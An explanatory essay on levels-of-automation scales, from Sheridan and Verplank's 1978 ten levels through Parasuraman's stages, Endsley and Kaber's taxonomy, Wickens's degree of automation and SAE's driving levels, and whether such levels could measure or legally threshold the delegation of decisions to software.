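# Levels-of-automation scales as graded measures of delegation

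## How automation scales grade the work a machine does

A levels-of-automation scale lists graded steps in how a person and a machine divide a task between them. The steps range from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything, and those in between include software that proposes an answer for a person to accept and software that acts unless someone stops it in time. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea machines. Others have since written scales for aircraft, cars and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The 1978 scale is still in use. According to *Human control of AI systems*, an article on how people supervise such agents, it still influences how organisations judge an agent's sophistication.

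Engineers use these scales to describe and compare designs. A regulator might want one to measure delegation, which means letting a machine do part or all of a task or decision that a person would otherwise do. If a government decided to cap, tax or slow the delegation of decisions to AI, it would need to quantify that delegation, because a cap limits an amount and a tax is charged per unit.

A count of the decisions that involve AI can hide large differences in how much the AI does. Suppose two banks each handle 10,000 loan applications a year. At the first, software recommends an answer, and a loan officer reads the file and decides. At the second, software decides and sends out the contract, and nobody at the bank looks at it. Both banks have 10,000 decisions involving AI. If a regulator instead counted only decisions made without human involvement, the first bank would score zero, but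 the second could also score zero by paying an employee to click a button on every contract.

A graded scale might allow a count between these two, giving some weight to a suggestion and more to an unsupervised action. Whether that works depends on what the levels describe and what sort of numbers they are.

### The ten levels

The scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report from the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm, with its own sensors and motors, that a person controls from a distance. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a US Navy laboratory that was developing an arm for a free-swimming submersible.

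The setting partly explains why the scale has grades. Deep water was dangerous for divers, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do the varied work there alone, but engineers could hand parts of the job to a computer. An experimental arm then under development at the laboratory would take a nut off a bolt using a stored program. It would grip the nut, turn it half a circle, pull, and check the force on the arm. If the nut still held, the arm let go and began again. Once the nut came free, control went back to the operator. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes the arm well, because it removed the nut itself but a person still chose which nut to remove and when. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank introduced the levels to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

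Most readers know the scale from a shorter version published two decades later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table below compares the two versions in condensed wording.

| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the human takes every decision and action |
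| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | The computer narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
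| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the human what it did | The computer acts, then must inform the human |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only on request | The computer informs the human only on request |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human if it decides the human should know | The computer informs the human only if it decides to |
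| 10 | The computer does the job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the human if it decides to | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

The 1978 and 2000 scales differ at both ends. At the bottom of the 1978 scale, the machine still does the physical work after a person decides what to do, which makes sense for an arm on the sea floor, where a person can't do the work by hand. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) interprets the lowest 1978 levels the same way. By contrast, at level 1 of the 2000 scale, the machine gives no help. At the top of the 1978 scale, the computer also decides whether to do the job at all. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), which uses the ten levels to rate the risk of AI tools for programmers, keeps this idea, but the 2000 scale no longer mentions it explicitly.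 The omission matters for counting decisions, because a machine that chooses when to act also affects how many decisions there are.

A bigger loss was the layout of the original table, which ran to three pages. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes two columns beside the description of each level, one for what the human does and one for what the computer does. The entries came from a small set of functions: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party about it. Arrows between the columns showed which steps depended on which.

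In level 1, the simplest row, the human gets the options, selects an action and starts it. Johnson and colleagues redraw level 6 and add the reporting step from level 8. In this version, the human can ask the computer to get the options and to select one. If the human approves, the computer starts the action, and afterwards it tells the human what it did if asked. Johnson and colleagues point out that the human is supposed to have enough time to stop the action, but the row includes no function for stopping it.

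Higher levels of automation give the person new work as well as moving existing work to the machine. The human column includes jobs that do not exist at level 1, such as approving a selection and asking for a report. The one-column list of 2000 describes only the computer's side, so it is easy to misread each level as moving more of a fixed amount of work from the person to the machine. Parasuraman and colleagues knew this, and wrote that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Sheridan and Verplank had gone further in 1978 and expected that better computers would place greater demands on some human functions while taking over others.

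Later accounts also left out two smaller qualifications. A footnote to the original table allowed for other variations on the levels, so the ten levels were never meant as a complete inventory. The original title restricted the scheme to "a single elemental decisive step", but according to Johnson and colleagues, researchers went on to apply the levels to all the activity of large systems of people and machines. Johnson and colleagues also quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

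### One loan at six levels

A loan decision is close to a single step, so it can show what the levels mean in office work. A customer asks a bank for $12,000, and the request goes to a loan officer.

At level 1 the officer reads the file, works out what the bank could offer, chooses an offer and sends the contract. At level 4 software proposes a single offer, say $9,000 over four years. She can ignore it, and if she agrees she still sends the contract herself. At level 5 the software proposes the same offer and sends the contract when she presses a button. At level 6 it selects the offer, notifies her at noon and sends the contract at five o'clock unless she stops it. At level 7 it sends the contract at once and then has to report it to her. At level 10 it selects the offer and sends the contract without regard to the officer. In the 1978 wording, it also determines whether the customer's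 request gets an answer.

The steps between levels change different things. From level 4 to level 5, the officer still makes the choice, and the software takes over only the sending. From level 5 to level 6, the effect of doing nothing changes. If she goes home early, the loan waits at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

The line between levels 5 and 6 can be hard to see in a working program. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which surveys programs that analyse data together with a user, describes one that sorts documents into topics. The program proposes merging or splitting groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change when the user clicks to accept. It is at level 5 if the proposal lapses when the time runs out, and at level 6 if the program then makes the change anyway. The screen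 might look the same in both cases.

From level 7 to level 9, the software does the same work on the loan, and only what the officer hears about it changes. She might never notice a move from 7 to 8, and the customer certainly would not. The 2025 review looked for all ten levels in its field and observed five, the highest being software that acts on its own and informs the user. The upper levels may therefore be less useful for describing the programs in that review than for describing what a regulator fears.

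Johnson and colleagues object that the scale mixes task work, such as selecting an action, with teamwork, such as approving and telling. The loan example gives this objection some support. A regulator mainly worried about mistakes would care most about the step from 6 to 7, where the officer loses her chance to stop a bad contract before it goes out. A regulator who wants the bank to remain answerable for its lending might care more about the step from 7 to 8, where she no longer receives an automatic report.

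### What sort of numbers the levels are

Whether it is valid to add or average levels depends on the type of scale they form. The usual classification, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out in 1946, has four types.

A nominal scale only names things. Bus route 40, for example, is neither twice route 20 nor ahead of it. One can count the buses on each route and find the busiest, but little else. An ordinal scale also ranks things, as finishing places in a race do. Ranks show who finished before whom and which runner came in the middle (the median), but the difference between two places has no fixed size, since second place may have beaten third by a second or by ten minutes.

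An interval scale has equal steps. The gap between 10 and 15 degrees Celsius is the same as the gap between 20 and 25, so differences and averages make sense. Ratios do not, because zero is just the freezing point of water. A temperature of 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as weight or money, has equal steps and a true zero, so all ordinary arithmetic works, including "twice as much" and "30 per cent of the total". A tax charged per unit needs a ratio scale, and so does a cap that limits a firm to half of what it did last year.

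The ten levels are ordinal at best. Neither version of the list gives the size of the steps, and the number of steps is a matter of choice. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, a survey of older research on automation in the cockpit and the factory, cites a five-step scale by Endsley and Kiris, from no automation to full automation. She notes that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and the flight management computer engaged for hours. An airliner at the last of these levels is at 3 out of 3 on the operators' scale, but it would hardly be at 10 out of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's, since the crew can see what the aircraft is doing and take over. Outside aviation, *Algorithms in the court*, a survey on the fairness of automated judging, used five steps for each part of a judge's decision.

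Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels are even ordinal, and their example fits the loan officer. Software that only finds the options ranks below software that chooses one. But if the lower-ranked software filters the options first, and she has no other way of learning what else the bank could offer, it is not obvious whether she or the software has more control over the loan.

Treating ranks as amounts can reverse a comparison. Suppose a bank makes equal numbers of decisions on car loans, mortgages and credit cards, at levels 2, 5 and 10 respectively. Its average level is about 5.7. A second bank makes all three kinds of decision at level 6, so it appears to delegate more. Since the numbers show only order, a scale that numbered its top step 12 instead of 10 would be equally valid. On that scale the first bank's average is about 6.3, so it now appears to delegate more, though neither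 bank has changed anything. The medians stay at 5 and 6 because the median depends only on order. A regulator can therefore use the median without further assumptions, but it misses some changes. For example, if the first bank raised its car loans from level 2 to level 5, its median would stay the same.

### From levels to a quantity

To get an amount out of ranks, somebody has to decide how much a decision at each level should count. Call the level L, and give each level a weight w(L) between 0 and 1, with 0 for a decision that counts as no delegation and 1 for one that counts as complete delegation. Let n be the number of decisions of a given kind, such as car loans. The weighted delegation quantity is then

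D = Σ n·w(L) / Σ n

where both sums run over all the kinds of decision that the firm makes. The top line adds up the decisions after scaling each by its weight, and the bottom line adds up the decisions as they are. D is 0 if every decision has weight 0, and 1 if every decision has weight 1. The weights should never fall as the level rises, or a firm could lower its score by automating more.

Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loan decisions a year, of which 6,000 are at level 4, 3,000 at level 6 and 1,000 at level 10. For illustration, let the weights for those levels be 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The weighted sum is 1,800 + 1,800 + 1,000 = 4,600, and dividing it by 10,000 gives D = 0.46. By this measure, the bank delegates as much as one that hands 46 per cent of its loan decisions entirely to software and makes the rest by hand. A different set of weights could give a different percentage.

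The yes-or-no count uses one such set, in which w is 0 for every level below some threshold and 1 from the threshold upwards. If the threshold is level 2, so that any help from a computer counts, the same bank has a D of 1. If it is level 6, where software goes ahead unless someone objects, D is 0.4. If it is level 7, where nobody can object in advance, D is 0.1. A regulator who prefers a simple count is therefore still choosing weights, and rather extreme ones, because they ignore all differences between levels on the same side of the threshold.

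A threshold also rewards small changes that cross it. If the line is at level 7, the bank can move the 1,000 fully automatic loans to level 6 by giving its officers five minutes to veto them. This lowers D from 0.1 to zero, even though five minutes may be too short for anyone to read a file. Under the graded weights, the same change lowers D only from 0.46 to 0.42, so the bank gains much less from a veto that nobody uses.

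D is an average, so it stays the same when a bank doubles its lending without changing its methods, while the sum in its numerator doubles. A tax on delegation, or a cap on the total amount of it, would therefore have to use the sum. The average is better for comparing a large bank with a small one, though a firm can lower it by adding thousands of trivial decisions that people make by hand.

This last trick works because n depends on what counts as one decision. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table graded only a single step, as its forgotten title specified. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. Their example is the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some cars failed the course because they could not deal with traffic, yet they were fully autonomous at the task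 of following an empty road.

A lending decision can be divided just as easily. Suppose software fetches the credit record, checks the applicant's income, computes a score and picks the terms, all without anyone looking, and the loan officer then accepts or rejects the result and sends the contract herself. If this counts as one decision, it is at level 4, and with the illustrative weight of 0.3 the bank's D is 0.3. If it counts as five decisions, four have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 0, so D is 0.8. The software and the officer do the same things in both cases, so a rule based on D has to define a decision before assigning weights.

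## The case for ranking systems by degree of automation

The same loan scored 0.3 when treated as one decision and 0.8 when treated as five because no rule specified how to divide it. Defenders of automation scales can partly solve this problem by dividing every task into the same few parts and grading each part separately. Parasuraman and colleagues did this in a 2000 paper, where the shortened ten-level list is one part of their model.

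"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. When a bank uses software to help process a loan application, fetching the credit record and checking the applicant's income is acquiring information, computing a score is analysing it, choosing the terms of the loan is selecting an action, and sending the contract is carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, so a system gets a profile of four levels instead of a single number. The bank's software has a high level in the first two stages. It is at level 4 in the third, because the loan officer can reject the terms it picks, and the fourth is manual because she sends the contract herself. The profile stays the same whether one counts the loan as one decision or as five.

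### Where the stages came from

The idea of separate scales grew out of work on air traffic control. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), which Wickens and Parasuraman helped edit, argued that the ten levels best describe how software selects an action and that information needs a parallel scale.

The council rated a system's automation of information by how far it does each of six things with raw data. The system can filter the data by highlighting the two aircraft most likely to come too close to each other, or go further and hide all the others. It can combine data, for example by working out from two aircraft's positions, headings and speeds how long they have before they meet. It can also send different information to different users, state how certain a result is, check sensors against each other, and understand what a user asks to see. A third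 scale, for carrying out the action, had only two positions. A controller who accepts a suggested instruction can speak it to the pilot or send it with one key press.

In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues separated acquiring information from analysing it, bringing the number of stages to four, and allowed more than two levels of automation for carrying out an action. They gave the example of an office photocopier, which may leave the user to sort the pages, sort them itself, or also collate and staple them.

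Levels can differ widely within one system. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. It had high automation in the first three stages but left a person in control of carrying out the action. A single number would hide either how much the computer does or that a person still has to act.

### How a designer picks the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as a design aid. A designer first decides which stages to automate and picks a provisional level for each. The 1998 report had already argued that a computer's ability to do a job is not reason enough to automate it. Its editors wanted designers to start from what people do badly, such as noticing rare events or projecting the paths of several aircraft, and to preserve what people do well, such as creative problem solving.

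The designer then checks whether the provisional levels could affect the human operator in four ways. Mental workload may fall or rise. Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what will happen next, may weaken. The operator may become complacent and stop checking a machine that has always been right, and may lose skills through lack of practice. If one of these effects looks serious, the designer changes the level and checks again.

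Levels that pass the first check go through a second, whose criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. A level that suits the operator may still be too high if the software often errs or if its errors are dangerous.

The National Research Council's recommendations for air traffic control illustrate the second check. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller has predictable results and carries little risk, so software can do it at a high level of automation. The result of an instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. For tasks with such uncertainty and risk, the council recommended that software go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. This limit applies only to selecting the action. Software could still collect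 and combine the radar data at a high level of automation, and the controller could still send the chosen instruction with a key press.

Parasuraman and colleagues accepted high automation of risky decisions when a person would have no time to respond. If a nuclear reactor develops a serious fault, for example, the control rods drop into the core automatically.

A designer who follows this procedure knows what to check, but not how to weigh, say, a lower workload against weaker situation awareness. Two careful designers could therefore choose different levels for the same task. That is tolerable in design, where each can test a prototype and revise it, but it would cause disputes if the levels determined a tax bill.

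### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

The engineers Mica Endsley and David Kaber noted in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) that designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. They explored the middle ground, which might keep operators involved and therefore aware of what the system was doing. Their taxonomy divides the work into four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level assigns each function to the person, the computer or both.

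| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3 Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4 Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5 Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6 Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
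| 7 Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8 Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9 Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10 Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Endsley and Kaber's scale and the 1978 scale both have ten levels, but the numbers do not match, so a regulator who wrote "level 7" into a rule would have to name the scale. Level 1 of the 1978 scale corresponds to batch processing, which Endsley and Kaber put at level 3. Unlike the 1978 scale, theirs has no separate levels for reporting, so a bank that stopped informing its loan officers would stay at the same level.

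The 1999 taxonomy also includes a case that the 1978 list omits, the rigid system. In such a system, the person makes the choice but can choose only among the computer's options, like the loan officer who cannot find out what else the bank could offer. Endsley and Kaber rank her software above blended decision making, where the computer shares in the selection but she can add her own options. One could argue for the opposite order, since the person does all the selecting in a rigid system (level 7).

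Dividing the work by function helps an experimenter see which part of the automation causes an effect. Endsley and Kaber tested thirty people in a simulation where the automation sometimes failed. In normal operation, performance improved most when the computer took over carrying out actions. When people and the computer generated options together, performance was worse than when either did it alone. A single list of levels would have made that hard to find, because the harm came from sharing one function and not from a higher overall level of automation.

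### Combining stages and levels into one ranking

A profile of four levels describes a system more fully than one number, but it does not show whether one system is more automated than another. Wickens, with the psychologists Linda Onnasch, Dietrich Manzey and others, proposed a way to rank profiles by what they call the degree of automation.

In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) explains the degree of automation with a system that helps pilots avoid collisions, reducing the four stages to two for simplicity. At the assessment stage, the system might show all nearby aircraft or, at a higher level, only the one that poses the greatest threat. At the decision stage, it might offer a choice between climbing and turning left. At a higher level, it orders the pilot to climb and sometimes makes the aircraft climb. The degree of automation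 rises with both level and stage.

The ranking rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else is equal:

1. A higher level at a given stage is more automation.
2. Automation of a later stage is more automation than automation of an earlier one.
3. It follows that higher levels combined with a greater number of automated stages are more automation.

The simplest comparisons between systems use only what Wickens and his colleagues call dominance. A system's profile consists of four levels, (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄), one for each stage in order. System B dominates system A if B's level is at least as high as A's at every stage and higher at one or more. This comparison doesn't require knowing how much higher B's levels are, or whether a step at one stage is worth as much as a step at another.

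Wickens and his colleagues illustrate the stages with hospital equipment that alerts staff to abnormal symptoms, combines the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommends a treatment and gives it through an automated infusion pump. Suppose two hospitals use such equipment at different degrees of automation, with each stage scored as manual (0), low (1) or high (2).

| Stage | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
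| Acquiring information | Monitor sounds an alert for abnormal symptoms (2) | The same (2) |
| Analysing information | Software lists several possible diagnoses (1) | Software gives one diagnosis (2) |
| Selecting an action | Doctor chooses the treatment unaided (0) | Software recommends treatments and the doctor chooses (1) |
| Carrying out the action | Nurse gives the drug by hand (0) | Infusion pump gives the drug and adjusts the flow (2) |

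Hospital A's profile is (2, 1, 0, 0) and hospital B's is (2, 2, 1, 2). B matches A at the first stage and is higher at the other three, so it has the higher degree of automation. Renumbering "high" as 5 or 50 would not change this result, unlike the result of the earlier comparison of two banks by their average levels.

The second postulate ranks some systems even when neither dominates the other. Suppose one clinic uses software only for diagnosis, and another uses software at the same level only to choose the treatment. Each clinic is more automated than the other at one stage, so neither dominates, but the second postulate ranks the clinic with automated treatment choice higher. Wickens gives a psychological reason for counting automation at later stages as a greater step: people remember and understand a situation better when they have to choose the action themselves. In practice, dominance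 often already gives the ranking, because systems that automate a late stage usually automate the earlier ones too. The postulates do not rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a late one, such as showing a pilot only the greatest threat against offering two manoeuvres.

In its 1998 report, the National Research Council described its scales as qualitative and relative, and said it did not intend them as ordinal. One possible reason is that its information scale covers six features. If one system filters heavily and another checks its sensors thoroughly, it is hard to say which is at the higher level, even within one stage. Wickens and his colleagues made a stronger claim by treating degree of automation as ordinal, but they limited it to comparisons that satisfy the postulates.

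A regulator could use such a ranking to tell whether a change increased or decreased automation. If a bank's software used to suggest an offer and now sends it unless the officer objects, with everything else unchanged, the degree of automation has gone up. The regulator can establish this without a table of weights, but cannot use the ranking to tell whether the change was larger than one at another bank.

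Ranking settings by degree of automation is also useful in adaptive automation, where a machine changes its share of the work while it runs. Handing work back to an operator requires knowing which settings give the operator more to do. A study for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviewed the limited research on adaptive automation and found that it generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation.

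### What the ranking is supposed to predict

Wickens defends the ranking mainly because it helps predict performance. He expects a higher degree of automation to bring better results while the automation works and worse results when it fails, and he compares this to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. He also expects the first failure to be the worst, because it takes people by surprise.

Wickens describes a test with a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts operate. People moved the arm by hand without guidance, by hand with an orange line showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice and six trials without a fault, wrong coordinates on the seventh trial led the arm into a table, and the warning for nearby hazards also failed. On the normal trials, the line improved speed and accuracy over unguided manual control, and the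 autopilot improved them further. On the failed trial, people with the autopilot did worst at keeping the arm away from the table and the no-go area, while those with only the line did little worse than those without guidance.

This is a fair test of the ranking because the autopilot included the orange line and added to it, which made the order of the three settings clear. The result also helps designers, who could choose the line to get part of the benefit with little of the risk. A pooled analysis of 18 experiments gives Wickens wider support, though it found only a weak link between degree of automation and situation awareness.

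A second experiment in the same talk shows that how well people cope with a failure of automation depends on more than the degree of automation. Software advised 48 people with experience of air traffic control on keeping aircraft apart. Eventually it gave advice that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes, and they coped much better with this first failure. The advice was equally automated for both groups, so a regulator who ranked systems only by degree of automation would miss a difference that mattered for safety.

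### The defences of 2018

The argument over the levels' usefulness peaked in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber wrote the lead article, and other researchers replied. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the complaints he discussed: that designers should not use certain levels at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they address the wrong design question.

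Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that Kaber conceded that single experiments give conflicting results and that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. He still defended the levels as "handy" and as the best thing researchers have to offer designers, who should not lose them before a replacement exists. He also pointed to their adoption by SAE International, the engineering body that defines levels of driving automation for cars. That adoption is evidence that engineers find a graded list convenient, but it does not show that the levels predict how drivers will behave.

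In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) recommends describing each level in more detail, explaining how the division of work affects the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong. His example is the SAE scale, where at level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver must take over on request. According to EE World, Kaber thought this level should involve the driver more, particularly in navigating, watching the surroundings and monitoring the system. He sees the scale as a way to tell designers what to expect from each division of work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who would consider dropping the levels, doubt that finer descriptions would make the predictions more accurate.

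Wickens (2017) argued in a reply, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the degree-of-automation model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. One reason for revising the model, as Kaber summarises it, is that people's responses sometimes jump between levels instead of changing smoothly. Wickens makes a narrower claim for the scale than Kaber does. He uses it to compare how much designs help in routine work and how much performance suffers when the automation fails, which only requires ranking the designs by degree of automation.

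Endsley, who drew up the 1999 taxonomy with Kaber, also kept the levels but gave them a smaller part. Her reply is titled *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*. By then she had set out a broader model in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), built around what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and to be able to take over when necessary. Her slides on the model, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, show the level as one choice alongside which function to automate and when. The ten levels of 1999 have become five: fully manual, help with implementing, help with deciding, supervisory control and full automation. Kaber notes that the model also covers the interface. On this view, a level is one of several inputs to a prediction about human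 oversight, so a regulator who recorded only the level would lack much of what Endsley considers important.

Sheridan, who helped invent the scale, made the most modest claims for it. EE World quotes his view that making a science of dividing work between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. In the 2000 paper, however, he and his co-authors had promised an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. His doubts are closer to his account of the 1978 report in his textbook, carried by O'Reilly. There he answers the criticism that the ten levels give no guidance on design by saying that the report was never meant to provide any. It was meant to show that automation is not all or nothing, which does not require levels that can be used in calculations.

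Another reply, *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), agreed with Kaber's article but called for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and observation of people using automation in the field.

Kaber later matched the competing methods to phases in the life of a system. He recommends using the 1999 levels in the concept phase to find feasible divisions of work and project their results. He recommends Wickens's degree of automation in both the concept phase and detailed design, where it can help designers find divisions of work that hold up when the automation fails. He also recommends his own descriptive levels for detailed design, with projections based on data from older systems. Once a system is in operation, he would observe how people and machines actually divide tasks and use the results to improve the levels for future designs. Many of the systems a regulator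 would have to measure are already in operation, and for those Kaber would start with observation.

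## The case for using levels as legal thresholds

A regulator can use levels as legal thresholds without adding or averaging them. It can rule that certain duties begin once a machine reaches a given level, much as a driver needs different classes of licence for a motorcycle and a lorry. For example, a bank supervisor could require a bank to keep a full record of every decision its loan software makes at level 6 or above. To apply this rule, the supervisor must be able to tell level 5 from level 6, but doesn't need to assign a numerical weight to either.

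Road law offers the most experience with this approach, because carmakers and governments already share a scale. SAE International, the engineering body whose levels Kaber cited in defence of his own, first published the scale in 2014 as J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dates from September 2026 and has new short descriptions of the levels. The previous edition (2021), of the same title, explains at length how the scale works and what its numbers mean.

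### What the driving levels grade

The scale grades who performs the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. The task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. SAE International notes that software may make some of these decisions too, for example by planning routes or choosing destinations for a fleet of driverless taxis. Delegating them does not raise the level, whereas on the 1978 scale a computer that decides whether to do the job at all is at the top.

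Fallback means taking over the driving, or bringing the car to a safe state, when the automation fails or reaches its limits. The safe state is usually a stop out of the way, such as on the hard shoulder. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a feature is designed to work. A feature might work only in slow motorway traffic.

Five questions then separate the six levels:

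1. Does the feature steer or control the speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is at level 0.
2. Does it do both at once? If it does only one, it is at level 1.
3. Does it also watch the road and respond fully to what happens there? If not, it is at level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever necessary? If not, it is at level 3.
5. Does it work only in a limited operational design domain? If so, it is at level 4, and if not, at level 5.

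The table shows what each answer means for the person in the car.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises the feature |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Drives in defined conditions | Need not supervise, but takes over after an alert or an evident fault |
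| 4 | Drives in defined conditions and performs the fallback | Travels as a passenger while the feature is on |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a person could, and performs the fallback | Travels as a passenger while the feature is on |

Level 5 requires less than its old name, "full driving automation", might suggest. A level 5 car may stop and wait in a blizzard that a human driver couldn't drive through either. In the 2021 edition, it may also operate only in the United States for legal or business reasons, provided it could handle every American road that an ordinary driver can.

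### Three features, three levels

*Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, illustrates levels 2, 3 and 4 with cars that people have been able to buy or ride in. Tesla sells cars with a system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the system is at level 2 because the driver must constantly watch the road and catch whatever it misses. Ford and BMW have also sold level 2 systems.

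Honda sold the first level 3 car in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz introduced a level 3 system in 2023. In the right conditions, such a car does all the driving, and the person behind the wheel may stop watching the road. The answer to the fourth question is no, because that person may still have to take over when the system signals.

Waymo has offered rides in driverless taxis since 2020. Its cars have to handle their own failures, since a passenger in the back can't take the wheel. They are at level 4 rather than level 5 because they serve only certain areas. According to Kommersant, no system had reached level 5 by early 2026.

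The levels apply to features, not to whole cars. In an example from SAE International, one car has adaptive cruise control (which adjusts the speed to keep a steady distance from the car ahead) at level 1, a motorway assistant at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and a parking feature at level 4. With all of them off, the driver is at level 0. The driver's duties can therefore change several times on the way to work, and a court applying a level-based law after a crash must know which feature was on at the time.

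### Why emergency braking does not count

Suppose a driver fails to notice a stopped lorry and her car brakes by itself. The car has detected the danger, chosen an action and carried it out without asking her. Judged as a single decision, this would be at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but a car whose only automation is emergency braking is at level 0 on SAE's scale.

SAE International's definition of driving automation includes the words "on a sustained basis", so the 2026 edition excludes emergency braking from the scale. Emergency braking takes over only for a moment, and the driver has to steer, choose her speed and watch the road both before and after it. The scale also excludes electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, and lane-keeping assistance that only nudges the car back into its lane. Warnings are excluded because they leave all the driving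 to the driver. But when a driverless taxi brakes for a stopped lorry, the braking is part of the sustained driving, so it falls within level 4.

This exclusion makes sense in a scale that sorts features by the driver's role. A driver must still watch the road even if her car might brake at the last moment, and a law that shifted responsibility to the carmaker on that basis would be dangerous. But a count of delegated decisions that followed the exclusion would miss some of the most important ones, since someone's life can depend on an emergency stop.

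### What SAE says about its own numbers

In the 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International states that a manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, rather than by measuring it. SAE International also considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively identify the level.

Three of its examples show that a level describes the intended division of work and not what is happening on the road. A level 5 feature does not drop to level 4 because it meets one road it cannot handle. If the person behind the wheel of a level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still at level 3, and that person is still supposed to take over. A prototype designed for level 4 stays at level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver supervises it throughout. The scope of the 2026 edition still defines roles by design and not by performance.

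The 2021 edition also rules out fractional levels. A feature that can pull over safely in most situations, but not all, is level 3 rather than level 3.5, because it sometimes needs a person to take over. A fraction would obscure what a user most needs to know, whether she has to be ready to take over. Even so, City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that Chinese firms advertised "L2.9 smart driving". The phrase suggests a car that almost drives itself, but its driver would have had exactly the same duties as in any other level 2 car.

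A higher level also does not mean a better system. SAE International calls its levels nominal, not ordinal, and says that they imply no ranking by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. Some airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers that keep everything else out. A level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs much more capable technology. SAE International explains that the scale combines two separate things, the division of work and the conditions in which it holds, and that an accurate description of most features has to state both.

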